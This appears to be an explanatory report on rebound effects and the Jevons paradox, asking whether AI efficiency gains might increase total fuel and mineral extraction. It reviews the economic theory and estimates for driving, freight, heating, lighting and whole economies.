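# Will AI efficiency gains increase total resource extraction through rebound effects?

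## What rebound effects are and how they are measured

A rebound effect is the part of an expected resource saving that disappears because greater efficiency leads people to use more. A car that needs less petrol per kilometre makes driving cheaper, so its owner drives further, and petrol use falls by less than it would have if the distance had stayed the same. Economists express the effect as a percentage of the expected saving. They call a rebound above 100% backfire, which means total resource use is higher than it would have been without the efficiency gain.

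Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question on a larger scale. AI systems can cut the energy that a building or factory uses, and the cost of labour and of finding and mining minerals, but the computing behind them also uses electricity and metals. It is not obvious whether AI will increase or reduce the extraction of fuel and ore, because the technology that saves a resource in one use makes other uses affordable. The outcome depends mostly on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices and on what they would have used without AI.

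### Jevons and the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate

In *The Coal Question* (1865), written amid worries that Britain was running through its coal, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines would increase coal consumption. Some of his contemporaries expected such engines to hold consumption steady or reduce it. Coal consumption in England had soared after James Watt introduced a steam engine far more efficient than Thomas Newcomen's, because cheaper power made steam worth using in a wide range of industries. Jevons wrote of the idea that economical use of fuel means less consumption, "The very contrary is the truth" (reprinted in Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*). Economists now call his claim the Jevons paradox. Missemer (2012) notes that the book is remembered almost entirely for it, although Jevons had more to say about resource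 depletion. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated". Clark and Foster (2001) record this remark in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* but defend the point about efficiency as pioneering.

The argument came back after the oil crises of the 1970s. Khazzoom (1980), in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, objected to how American officials forecast the savings from efficiency standards. If a standard raised an appliance's efficiency by 1%, officials cut forecast energy demand by 1%, which ignored any increase in the appliance's use. Besen and Johnson (1981), in *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, replied that a mandatory standard raises the combined cost of buying and running an appliance, since otherwise people would presumably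 have bought the efficient model already. People would then want less of the service the appliance provides, so energy use would have to fall. Besen and Johnson granted that Khazzoom's result was possible in some circumstances.

Len Brookes, a British energy economist, argued that if real energy prices stay fixed, efficiency gains raise a whole economy's energy consumption above what it would have been without them. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*, named this claim the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate. Saunders showed that neoclassical growth theory, the textbook account of how capital, labour and technology produce growth, allows this outcome under fairly reasonable conditions, but noted that this did not prove the postulate.

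Fifteen years later, Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review of more than 500 studies for the UK Energy Research Centre, judged the postulate unverified because the theory relied on stylised models and the evidence was indirect. Sorrell thought backfire more likely for some technologies than for others. Steam engines and electric motors changed how whole industries produced things and probably raised total energy use, whereas thermal insulation does little except keep heat in and probably lowers it. AI looks more like the steam engine, at least where firms use it to reorganise production.

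### The rebound formula

The usual definition is

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

where the expected saving is what an engineer would calculate if everyone went on using the service exactly as much as before. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A better model should save 10. If consumers and markets respond by using 1 kilowatt-hour more, the actual saving is 9 and the rebound is 10%.

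Suppose the energy needed per unit of some service falls by 20%, and people respond by using 12.5% more of the service. Energy use is then 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9 of its old level. The saving is 10% instead of the 20% expected if use of the service had not changed, so the rebound is 50%. If people had used 25% more of the service, energy use would have stayed the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the rebound would have been 100%. Any larger increase would push energy use above its old level, which is called backfire.

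Direct rebound is extra use of the service that became cheaper, such as more heating from a more efficient boiler. Indirect rebound is the resource use that people cause by spending the saved money on something else. In *The Rebound Effect*, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) give the example of a household that puts its heating savings towards an overseas holiday. Economy-wide rebound is the total effect after prices, incomes, investment and growth have also adjusted.

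Authors define these effects differently. Sorrell includes the fall in energy prices, and any extra use that follows, in the indirect effect, while Gillingham and colleagues find that the term most often covers only re-spending. They also warn against simply adding the effects together, since estimates of one may already include another. If a driver spends all the petrol savings on more driving, none are left to spend on a flight, so the two effects can't both be counted in full.

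Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, recommend defining the efficiency gain narrowly, at the level of the device or process, and the resulting energy use as widely as possible. Studies usually count energy use only within one country. Estimates of total extraction have to cover the whole world, because when one country buys less oil, oil becomes cheaper for everyone else.

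### How buyers' response to price sets the rebound

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by 1%, given here as a positive number. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut raises purchases by roughly 5%.

For a simple case, let energy be the only cost of a service, and let the demand for the service have a constant elasticity e. Call the price of energy P and the efficiency ε, meaning units of service per unit of energy. One unit of service then costs P/ε, and the quantity of service that people want is

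S = k (P/ε)^(−e)

where k is a constant that sets the size of the market. Producing S takes S/ε of energy, so energy use is

E = k P^(−e) ε^(e−1)

If the energy price stays constant, energy use therefore varies with efficiency raised to the power (e − 1). Dimitropoulos and Sorrell reach the same rule using percentage changes, where the response of energy use to efficiency equals the response of service demand minus one.

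If e is 0, people do not react and the full saving remains. If e is 1, the extra use cancels the saving exactly. Backfire occurs when e is above 1. For small efficiency gains, the rebound equals e. For large gains, the two differ slightly. The 50% rebound in the example above corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.53. A doubling of efficiency cuts energy use by 29% when e is 0.5 and raises it by 41% when e is 1.5.

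Many studies estimate rebound from how drivers respond to fuel prices. This works if drivers respond to a cheaper kilometre in the same way whatever made it cheaper. In an example from Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, a 1% fall in fuel cost per kilometre raises driving by 0.10%. A 10% improvement in fuel efficiency then cuts petrol use by about 9%, and the rebound is 10%. Researchers use fuel prices because they vary a good deal and data on them are plentiful, while the efficiency of the cars on the road changes slowly.

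Several faults in the method push the estimate up. People who expect to drive a lot have a reason to buy an efficient car, so high efficiency can accompany high mileage without causing it. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell cite work by Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender on American car travel, in which an ordinary regression that ignored this problem overstated the short-run rebound by 88% and the long-run rebound by 53%, though other factors may have contributed. Estimates from years of rising prices will probably also exaggerate the response to an efficiency gain, which resembles a price fall. Households insulate their lofts when fuel is expensive, and the insulation stays there when fuel gets cheaper, so demand falls more when prices rise than it recovers when they fall.

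It is less clear whether drivers notice fuel efficiency as much as they notice fuel prices. Gillingham and colleagues found one study in which drivers responded less to efficiency than to prices, one in which they responded more, and one with no difference. The direct rebound estimates that Gillingham and colleagues trust most, for driving and household electricity in rich countries, are still well below the 100% needed for backfire.

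### Why a small cost share shrinks the effect

Energy is almost never a service's only cost. If it makes up a share s of the total cost, a 1% gain in efficiency lowers the full price of the service by only s × 1%, and the rebound is roughly s × e instead of e. Backfire occurs only if the elasticity e is above 1/s.

Go back to the 20% cut in energy per unit and the elasticity of 0.53, but let energy be a tenth of the cost. The full price falls by 2%. People use about 1% more of the service, energy use drops by 19%, and the rebound is about 4%, where it was 50% before. For backfire the elasticity would have to exceed 10. Sorrell mentions electronic appliances as a case where electricity is too small a part of the cost to have much influence on how people use them. (An elasticity measured against fuel cost alone, like the 0.10 for driving, has the cost share built into it already and needs no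 second correction.)

Purchase prices and time can limit the rebound effect further. Efficient equipment often costs more to buy: in 2006, according to Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, a high-efficiency condensing boiler in Britain cost £200 to £300 more than a conventional one. A driver with a more efficient engine still has to spend the same time on each journey. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell single out computing as an area where purchase prices have not limited the effect, because machines have become cheaper and better as they became more efficient.

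Sorrell and Dimitropoulos point out that a small energy share of costs implies a small rebound only if energy is the only input saved. New technology often saves labour and capital too, and then the price of the product falls by far more than it would from the energy saving alone. The rebound may therefore be large even when it looks negligible based on the energy saving alone.

### Resource savings, labour savings and cheaper extraction

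For AI this means keeping apart several changes that people tend to lump together under "efficiency".

Jevons had in mind efficiency gains that reduce the resources used per unit of output. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites Google's figure of a 33-fold reduction within one year in the energy used for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps, and warns that this could stimulate more use. If the number of prompts stayed the same and the median represented all of them, Google would use 97% less energy for these prompts. This is the expected saving that a rebound could reduce. Total energy use would rise only if Google handled more than 33 times as many prompts.

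The rebound formula does not work when AI saves labour but no resources. Suppose AI halves the labour needed to build a house, that labour was 40% of the cost, and the house takes as much steel as before. The expected steel saving is zero, so the formula would divide by zero and, strictly speaking, there is no rebound. But the house is 20% cheaper. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, builders put up about 12% more houses and use about 12% more steel. Elasticity no longer has to exceed 1 for the industry's resource use to rise; any positive elasticity is enough. The effect across the economy is harder to determine, since buyers may cut back on other things and builders may change their materials.

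In 1992, Saunders described the extra energy use that follows from efficiency gains in other inputs as "a kind of 'backfire'". Some writers on AI use rebound terms in a similarly broad way. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks that draws on specialists' judgement, counts resource use that follows from freed time or capital as indirect rebound. This broader usage does little harm as long as readers don't take it to imply a potential resource saving where there was none.

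When extraction gets cheaper, a phone or a power cable still contains as much copper as before, so there is no expected resource saving for a rebound to offset. If the price of copper falls by 10% and the demand elasticity is 0.5, buyers take about 5% more. How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of supply, which is how much more mines produce for each 1% rise in price. A resource saving can also lower the price of copper, but it does so by reducing demand, which discourages mining, whereas cheaper extraction makes mining more attractive.

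A single AI system that runs the trucks at a copper mine might reduce diesel use per tonne, replace some of the drivers, and make poorer ore worth digging. Only the diesel saving can cause a rebound in the strict sense. But the mine's copper output may also grow, and that could easily affect total extraction more than the diesel rebound does.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

An increase in resource use after an efficiency gain counts as rebound only if the gain caused it, as Gillingham and colleagues argue. Use can also rise because populations and incomes grow, and people then want more heating and transport whether or not boilers and engines improve.

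Total energy use can rise even when the rebound is below 100%, because demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Suppose that in the earlier example energy use starts at 100 and such growth raises demand for the service by 30% over some years. Without the efficiency gain, energy use would have reached 130. With it, and with the same 12.5% response to the lower cost, energy use is 130 × 0.8 × 1.125 = 117. The expected saving was 26 and the actual saving is 13, so the rebound is still 50%. Comparing only the two dates would show efficiency improving and consumption rising by 17%, which could be mistaken for evidence that Jevons was right, even though consumption would have risen more without the efficiency gain. Similarly, if the number of Gemini prompts grew 40-fold in a year, much of that growth might come from new users and better answers rather than cheaper energy.

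Brookes objected that this calculation takes the 30% growth as given when it estimates what energy use would have been without the efficiency gain. If the growth depended on the efficiency gain, energy use would not have reached 130 without it, and the saving measured against that figure did not occur. The objection is weak for loft insulation, since few people would credit insulation with much of a country's growth, but it is strong for the steam engine. British coal figures from before and after Watt cannot by themselves show how much of the rise the better engine caused.

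## Direct rebound: how users respond to cheaper energy services

Economists know most about the direct rebound for car travel, because governments collect figures on traffic and fuel sales every year. Most estimates for driving in rich countries fall between 10 and 30%, and those for home heating are broadly similar. The evidence on lighting, industry and poor countries is thinner, and some of it suggests much larger effects.

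### Car travel

The OECD working paper *The Rebound Effect in Road Transport* is a meta-analysis of 1,138 estimates from 76 studies, the largest collection of estimates for driving. The average rebound is about 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run. At the long-run average, if cars needed 10% less fuel per kilometre, their total fuel use would eventually fall by about 7%. The estimates differ mainly because researchers used different time horizons, elasticities and statistical methods, and because incomes and petrol prices varied. Pooling the estimates reduces random error but can't correct a flaw shared by many of the studies.

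Small and Van Dender (2005), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, used annual data on the American states from 1966 to 2001. They estimated equations for miles driven, the number of vehicles and fuel efficiency together, since each can affect the others. They found a rebound of 4.5% within a year and 22.2% in the long run. Drivers closed about a fifth of the remaining gap to their eventual mileage each year, so the rebound would be roughly 15% after five years. The delay may be partly because people take time to move house.

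The effect also shrank. At the incomes and fuel costs of 1997 to 2001, Small and Van Dender estimate it at 2.2% in the short run and 10.7% in the long run. They attribute the decline mostly to rising incomes. A trip takes time as well as petrol, and as wages rise that time is worth more, so petrol becomes a smaller share of the trip's full cost. Cheap fuel also reduced the effect. If petrol had cost 58% more in those years, the long-run figure would have been 15.3%.

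The decline is better established than its cause. When Small and Van Dender split the data into three twelve-year periods, the long-run estimates were 18%, 20% and 8%, which looks more like a drop in the 1990s than a steady fall as people got richer. Hymel and Small (2014), in *The Rebound Effect for Automobile Travel*, extended the data to 2009 and estimated a long-run rebound of 29.5% for the whole period and 17.8% for its last ten years. They again found that higher incomes reduced the rebound, but the response to fuel costs jumped around 2003, when petrol was getting more expensive. Press coverage and unstable prices explained about half of the jump. They also cite work by Jonathan Hughes and colleagues that found richer people's petrol demand responded more to price.

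Surveys of individual households give a much wider range. Small and Van Dender report estimates from zero to about 90%, including two American studies that found 4% using a 1995 survey and 87% using a 1997 one. Both studies used a single year of data, when fuel prices differed only between states, and states with expensive fuel also differ in population density, so I would not put much weight on either extreme. But *Heterogeneous Rebound Effects in Individual Mobility*, which models both car ownership and distance driven in German households, also gives a high range, 30 to 80%.

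The assumed size of the rebound can matter a good deal for policy. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed weakening American fuel economy standards, arguing that the existing ones would lead to more than 12,000 additional deaths. Extra driving contributed most to that number, because officials had raised the assumed rebound from 10% to 20%. Gillingham (2020), in *The Rebound Effect and the Proposed Rollback of U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, reviewed the recent literature and concluded that the central estimate should be closer to 10%.

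### Do drivers treat efficiency like cheaper fuel?

Many studies make the mistake of inferring the response to efficiency from the response to fuel prices. In *Estimating Direct Rebound Effects for Personal Automotive Travel in Great Britain*, Stapleton, Sorrell and Schwanen (2015) tested how much this matters by running 108 versions of their model on British data for 1970 to 2011. When they used fuel prices or fuel cost per kilometre as the explanatory variable, the estimated rebound was between 9 and 36%, with a mean of about 19%. When they used fuel efficiency itself, they found little evidence of long-run rebound. Greene, in *Rebound 2007*, found something similar for the United States, where petrol prices affected how far people drove between 1966 and 2007 but the data did not support a direct effect of efficiency.

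The difference may arise because drivers see the price of petrol every time they fill up, and newspapers report it when it rises. Few people work out what a more efficient engine saves them per trip. Drivers also seem to react more to bad news than to good. In the version of Hymel and Small's model that allows for this, the long-run response in 2000–2009 was 25.5% for price rises and 4.2% for price cuts. They used the 4.2% figure for efficiency gains because these also make driving cheaper. They acknowledge that the data could hardly settle the matter and that, statistically, they could just as well have treated efficiency gains like price rises. The estimated rebound for that decade is therefore 4%, 18% or 25%, depending on how drivers are assumed to respond to efficiency gains.

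Stapleton and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect, because the average efficiency of a country's cars changes slowly and they had only 42 yearly observations. Their result therefore doesn't show that the true effect is zero. Linn (2013), in *The Rebound Effect for Passenger Vehicles*, found a large response to efficiency after dropping three assumptions, at least one of which was made in every earlier study. The first was that drivers respond to fuel prices and efficiency in the same way. The second was that efficient cars are otherwise no different from inefficient ones. If efficient cars tend to be small and uncomfortable, people may drive them less for that reason, and a simple comparison will hide some of the rebound. The third was that a car's efficiency is unrelated to the features of the household's other cars. In a family with two cars, making one more efficient may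 only shift trips from the other, so the mileage of a single car is a poor guide to the total.

Comparing the mileage of people who bought different cars can give a misleading picture of the rebound. Electric cars usually cost less to run per mile, so a rebound should make people drive them more. Axios' *EVs are driven less than gas-powered models* (2023) reports a study of odometer readings from used cars listed between 2016 and 2022, in which fully electric cars averaged nearly 4,500 fewer miles a year than conventional ones. The researchers suggest that fewer high-mileage drivers had switched and that many owners also kept a petrol car. Low running costs did not cause the low mileage. Among conventional cars, the same kind of comparison can overstate the rebound, because heavy drivers prefer efficient models.

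Distance is also an incomplete measure of what drivers gain. Manufacturers can use a more efficient engine to move a heavier, more powerful car, and Stapleton and colleagues note that new cars in the European Union have been gaining weight and power for decades. Cheaper driving may also reduce lift sharing, so that more cars carry the same number of people.

Overall, 10 to 30% still seems a fair range for the long-run rebound in driving in rich countries, with the lower half more likely for efficiency standards.

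### Freight and industrial production

Haulage firms have more reason than private drivers to track fuel costs. *Fuel Costs, Economic Activity, and the Rebound Effect for Heavy-Duty Trucks* estimates the long-run rebound in the United States at 30% for tractor-trailers, which do most long-distance haulage, and 10% for vocational vehicles, such as refuse trucks and concrete mixers. It makes sense that refuse trucks respond less, since cheaper diesel does not increase the amount of refuse to collect. Nearly all of the effect came from existing trucks covering more miles rather than from firms buying more trucks. In the short run, operators also moved work from less efficient tractor-trailers to more efficient ones.

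A factory can respond to an energy saving by selling more, because its product is cheaper, or by using more energy in place of labour or materials. The first response is usually small because energy is a small part of most products' cost, but it can be larger for cement or aluminium, where energy is a much bigger share.

Jan Bentzen (2004) used energy prices and several decades of industry data to estimate a rebound of about 24% for American manufacturing as a whole. Studies of single firms can be misleading about an industry's rebound. A steelworks that cuts its costs may expand a great deal by taking customers from its rivals, which then use less energy. The firm's energy use could rise while the industry's falls.

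Researchers agree less about industry than about driving. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis that found too little evidence to assume that efficiency gains reduce total industrial energy use. This finding leaves backfire possible but does not show that it happens.

### Heating, cooling and saturation

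For home heating and cooling in rich countries, estimates of the direct rebound mostly range from about 5 to 40%. Some come from household responses to energy prices, as with cars. Others come from trials in which researchers compare fuel use, and sometimes indoor temperatures, before and after a home gets insulation or a better boiler. The trials avoid the fuel-price problem, but they overstate rebound if researchers attribute the whole shortfall in expected savings to it. If the insulation has gaps, for example, the home will save less than engineers expected even if the occupants change nothing.

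The rebound from insulating a home depends heavily on how warm the home was before. Suppose it is 6°C outside, and heating energy is proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. A poor household keeps its home at 15°C, and insulation then halves the heat lost per degree. If the household stays at 15°C, it uses half as much energy. If it turns the heating up to 18°C, it saves a third, and the rebound is 33%. At 21°C it saves only a sixth, and the rebound is 67%. The rebound would reach 100% only if the household heated its home to 24°C, which few people want. A rich household that already kept its home at 21°C has little reason to turn the heating up.

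Economists call this saturation: once people have nearly as much of a service as they want, making it cheaper does not lead them to use much more. British data fit the idea. The poorest tenth of households respond about twice as strongly to gas prices as the richest tenth, and when low-income homes received efficient heating, the direct rebound was in many cases close to 100%. (The temperature example assumes that the whole house was heated before. A family that used to heat one room can start heating the others, and the rebound can then be larger.)

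Appliances are an even clearer case of saturation. NRDC, an American environmental group, argues in *Is the Rebound Effect for Real?* that efficient home appliances produce no rebound at all, since owning a better dishwasher does not give anyone more dishes to clean. The claim may be slightly too strong, since people might run half-empty loads, but the effect is surely small. For total electricity use in European homes, however, Magazzino (2026), in *Energy Efficiency Gains and the Rebound Effect*, advises governments not to count on one-for-one savings from efficiency programmes.

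Most of the world's unmet demand for energy services is in poorer countries, where there are far fewer good studies. In one of the few randomised trials, Munyehirwe, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Efficiency and Local Macro Rebound Effects*, examined a Rwandan government pilot that subsidised efficient biomass stoves in randomly chosen villages. Families with the new stoves need less fuel, which can lower its price in the village market and lead neighbours with old stoves to burn more. A study of only the families with new stoves would miss this. The size and shape of the effect depended on local conditions, so the trial's results can't be reduced to a single percentage that applies elsewhere. Bordón-Lesme, Chen and Freire González (2025), in *Worldwide Rebound Effects*, estimate direct and indirect rebound for 43 countries with one method, because earlier studies used approaches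 too different to compare.

### Two centuries of lighting

Lighting shows how much use can grow when people start with far less of a service than they want. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson reconstructed the price and use of artificial light in the United Kingdom in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006). In 1800 most people had candles or simple oil lamps and used them sparingly. By 2000 a given amount of light cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, and the average person used about 6,500 times as much. Lamps had become roughly a thousand times as efficient, so energy use per person for lighting rose about 6.5-fold.

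Incomes had also risen 15-fold, and richer people would have bought more light at any price, so the increase in use does not by itself show backfire. If the whole increase were a response to price, the elasticity over the two centuries would be about 1.1. If use would have grown 15-fold with income anyway, price explains the remaining 430-fold increase, and the elasticity is about 0.76. Under the simple rule that energy use rises only when the elasticity is above 1, the first estimate implies backfire and the second does not. Some of the fall in price also came from cheaper fuel rather than better lamps.

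The price elasticity varied widely around its long-run average. Fouquet and Pearson later estimated that it rose to about 1.7 in the late nineteenth century, when gas lighting was spreading, and fell quickly in the twentieth. Better lamps probably raised energy use for a time, as people lit shops, streets and rooms that had been dark, until fewer places they wanted to light remained.

Demand for public lighting took longer to saturate. Between 1920 and 1995, British electric street lamps became about 20 times as efficient, yet their total electricity use grew to 30 times its earlier level, while the road network grew by only half. The lamps therefore produced 600 times as much light, or 400 times as much per kilometre of road. Part of this increase came from electric lamps replacing gas ones and from faster traffic needing brighter roads, rather than from rebound.

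Estimates for recent lighting are much lower. NRDC, citing US government and International Energy Agency data, puts rebound at less than 12% of the gains from more efficient lighting. A living room that is already bright enough does not need more light when bulbs become cheaper to run. But cheap LEDs have also spread to gardens, which a study of how long people leave their living-room lamps on would miss.

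### Uses that do not exist yet

These estimates are a reasonable starting point where AI saves energy in a service that people in rich countries already buy, such as office heating or parcel delivery. He et al. use the 32% road-transport figure this way because AI-specific estimates do not yet exist for the sectors they cover. But that figure is an average for ordinary efficiency gains, and a driverless lorry also removes the driver's wages, which can lower the price of a delivery much more than a fuel saving does.

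The figures are much less useful for services that AI makes possible for the first time. An economist in 1800 who measured how many more candles people bought when tallow got 10% cheaper would have learned very little about the demand for floodlit stadiums, which did not yet exist.

An error in the elasticity also matters more when the efficiency gain is large. With a 10% gain, the simple rule predicts that energy use falls by about 6% if the elasticity is 0.3 and rises by about 5% if it is 1.5. With a 30-fold gain, which is possible in AI computing, energy use falls by 91% in the first case and grows more than fivefold in the second. We can't determine which elasticity is closer for AI from evidence on drivers, because cars improved slowly and drivers had limited time to travel.

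## Economy-wide rebound: mechanisms and estimates

Most estimates of economy-wide rebound range from about 50% to 100%, well above the 10% to 30% typical for driving. Nobody can observe the same economy with and without an efficiency gain, so economists rely on models or on statistical inference from national figures. Both methods have serious weaknesses, and the estimates near 100% are the most open to doubt.

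### How a saving in one industry raises energy use in others

If all the lorries in a country needed 20% less diesel, hauliers would drive somewhat further, which is the direct rebound. Freight would also get cheaper, leaving shops and their customers with money to spend on other things, nearly all of which take some energy to produce. This respending effect is usually small. Energy makes up about 3% of spending in the United States, so if people spread $100 of savings over their usual purchases, only about $3 would go to energy. Böhringer and Rivers (2018), in *The Energy Efficiency Rebound Effect in General Equilibrium*, therefore put respending at 3% of the expected saving.

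Building the efficient lorries also takes energy. If a new engine saves 100 units of energy over its life but takes 8 more units to manufacture than the old one, the extra manufacturing energy offsets 8% of the expected saving, even if nobody drives further.

Lower energy prices usually matter more. When hauliers buy less diesel, the oil price falls, and motorists, airlines and factories burn more. If oil companies pumped the same amount at any price, the price would fall until other users bought all the oil the hauliers had saved, so extraction would not change and the rebound would be 100%. If the companies instead cut output sharply at the slightest fall in price, the price would hardly move and other users would have little reason to burn more.

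A small extension of the simple demand model gives the size of this effect. Let e be the elasticity of demand for the energy service, as before, and h the elasticity of energy supply. If every user of a fuel becomes g% more efficient and the price of the fuel changes by p%, demand for the fuel changes by about (e − 1)g − ep per cent, and supply changes by hp per cent. The two must be equal, which gives a rebound of

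R = e(1 + h) ÷ (e + h)

When e is 0.5, the rebound is 50% if the fuel price stays fixed. If the price can fall, the rebound is 60% when h is 2 and 75% when h is 0.5. Cheaper fuel cannot cause backfire by itself, because the price falls only if total demand has fallen. As long as e is below 1 and producers respond to price at all, the rebound stays below 100%. The price effect can weaken over time, because low prices discourage investment in new wells and the lost capacity pushes prices back up. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) gives shale oil as an example of such cycles.

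Buyers may also shift towards goods that take a lot of energy to make, since an efficiency gain lowers the price of cement or air freight by more than the price of a haircut. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020), a survey of the evidence, cites a comparison by the economist Arthur van Benthem. Many products sold in developing countries are far more efficient than those that rich countries had at the same income, yet developing economies use about as much energy per unit of output as the rich ones did then. More energy-intensive consumption offset part of the savings, as did the outsourcing of industry, which is not rebound. Rising incomes also change what people buy. In a model that separates the effect of income from that of cheaper energy services, Rob Hart put the rebound at 50%.

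Finally, an efficiency gain makes the economy more productive, which raises the return on investment. Firms then build more factories and offices, which also use energy. In Stern's example, based on Saunders's growth model, energy makes up a tenth of costs and labour six tenths. The rebound is about 78% while capital is fixed and 83% once it has grown. The difference is modest because a saving on a tenth of costs cannot raise output by much.

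### What each method leaves out

No method covers all of these mechanisms well.

| Method | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending models with fixed prices | Direct rebound and respending | Lower energy prices, investment and growth |
| General equilibrium models | Respending, energy prices, shifts between goods, and growth if capital can adjust | Usually the energy and money needed for efficient equipment; goods that do not exist yet |
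| Growth models with a single product | Substitution between inputs, and growth | Shifts between goods and, in Saunders's version, changes in the energy price |
| Growth accounting | Extra output credited to better technology | Most other responses |
| Time-series models | Whatever follows the gain within the period studied | Anything that happens at the same moment as the gain, including energy used to make the equipment |
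| Energy forecasting models | Direct rebound for some services, and energy prices | Respending, shifts between goods, and growth |

Omitting a mechanism can make a rebound estimate too high as well as too low. Of the 21 general equilibrium studies that Brockway and colleagues reviewed, only one included the cost of efficient equipment in its main estimate. The others treated the efficiency gain as free. This understates the rebound by leaving out the energy needed to make the equipment, but overstates it by giving people more money to respend than they would really have.

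### How general equilibrium models reach their results

A general equilibrium model represents an economy as a set of linked markets in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. Researchers run the model with and without an efficiency gain and compare energy use. The most important assumption is usually the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers replace one input with another when relative costs change. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the cost of energy services relative to labour and capital leads firms to use about 5% more energy services per unit of those inputs.

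Böhringer and Rivers start with an economy that makes one product and hold the energy price fixed. The rebound is then

R = θσ + α

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs, θ is the cost share of those other inputs, and α is energy's share of the economy. With American figures (0.97, 0.5 and 0.03), substitution contributes 48.5% and respending 3%.

They then add four more channels, one at a time, for a gain in energy-intensive industries. Shifts between goods add about 1 percentage point. This effect depends on how readily consumers swap one good for another and how much industries differ in energy intensity. If all industries were equally energy-intensive, it would be zero, and a gain in an industry that uses little energy would shift spending in a way that saves energy. Growth adds about 2 points. Lower energy prices add about 10 points if the supply elasticity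 is 2 and 23 if it is 0.5. Changes in how much people choose to work subtract about half a point. The total rebound is roughly 64 to 77%.

Using a detailed model of the world economy, Böhringer and Rivers found a similar rebound of 67% for a 1% efficiency gain in American manufacturing. Substitution and respending accounted for 51 percentage points of this, and the adjustment of prices, industries and investment for the other 16. Halving the elasticities of substitution lowered the total to about 47%, while doubling them raised it above 100%. Savings in oil products led to more rebound than savings in coal, partly because the model assumed that coal producers respond four times as strongly to price as oil producers. The published version, *The energy efficiency rebound effect in general equilibrium* (2021), keeps the same four channels and warns against relying on costless technical advances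 to solve problems such as climate change.

The right elasticity is uncertain. Böhringer and Rivers took 0.5 from one econometric study. Stern cites research that puts it between 0.6 and 1, which would imply a larger rebound. In another general equilibrium model, Derek Lemoine used values averaging 0.33 across industries and found a rebound of 38%. Much of the disagreement between these models therefore comes from the elasticity, which economists find hard to measure, and adding detail to the models does not make the elasticity more certain.

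Lemoine's rebound estimates also differ by industry, at 28% for efficiency gains outside the energy sector and 80% for gains within it. A refinery or power station that needs less energy can sell its output more cheaply, which encourages energy use in every other industry.

### Averages across 33 studies

The broadest collection of estimates is the review by Brockway and colleagues, which covers 33 studies. The 21 general equilibrium studies have an average rebound of 58% and a median of 55%, and 13 of them give about 50% or more. Gains by households and gains by producers lead to effects of similar size. The spread is very wide, though. When researchers varied their own assumptions, the rebound ranged from −5% to 250%. (A negative rebound means that energy use falls by more than engineers would expect from the efficiency gain alone.)

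Some of the spread in estimates comes from differences in the area each study covers. One model gives a rebound of more than 130% for Scotland, while another gives about 30% for the United Kingdom. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so its power stations can expand a great deal when their costs fall. A model of Scotland alone counts the fuel Scottish power stations burn for export but not the fuel that English power stations no longer need.

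Only three of the 21 models estimate worldwide rebound, which is the measure that matters for total extraction. Their estimates are about 47% for gains in German industry, 65 to 90% for gains in particular sectors in China, the European Union or the United States, and 76% for a gain across all production outside the energy sector. In the German case, the rebound was smaller worldwide than within Germany because German firms took business from foreign competitors, which then used less energy. Even so, the worldwide estimates are generally no lower than the national ones.

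The 12 studies that used other methods average 71%. Much of the gap between this figure and the 58% comes from two studies with odd results, without which the average is about 61%. In one, country estimates range from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia. The other, by Morakinyo Adetutu and colleagues, covers 55 countries and gives a rebound of 90% in the short run and −36% in the long run. Stern attributes the reversal to the form of their equation, which makes the long-run saving 13 times the short-run saving, so a short-run saving of about 10% becomes a long-run saving of more than 130%.

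Four of the 12 studies use growth accounting, and their rebound estimates average only 46%. Brockway and colleagues think this method almost certainly underestimates rebound. It treats the fall in energy use per unit of GDP as the efficiency gain, but that fall is what remains after most of the rebound has happened.

Brockway and colleagues give particular weight to a model of the world economy by Terry Barker and co-authors, which has parameters estimated from data and simulates real efficiency policies instead of a hypothetical costless efficiency gain. In the model, rebound from the policies in the International Energy Agency's 2006 outlook reaches about 50% by 2030, mostly because output rises.

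They conclude that economy-wide rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings, and they stress that very different methods give similar results. Agreement among the general equilibrium models is weaker evidence, because nearly all of them assume that efficiency gains cost nothing and use the same family of equations. An error in these shared assumptions could therefore affect the 21 studies together.

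### Estimates from national statistics

In *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019) tried to avoid most of these assumptions by working directly from American data. They used figures on energy use, energy prices and GDP, monthly for 1992 to 2016 and quarterly for 1973 to 2016. Their equations predict each variable from recent values of all three. The prediction errors reflect unexpected events, which economists call shocks, but each error combines several shocks.

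To separate the shocks, Bruns and colleagues used independent component analysis, which searches for the combinations of errors that are least related to one another. They treated the shock with the largest immediate effect on energy use as an efficiency gain. Energy use fell at first after this shock, then rose again until the saving had disappeared after four years, a rebound of around 100%.

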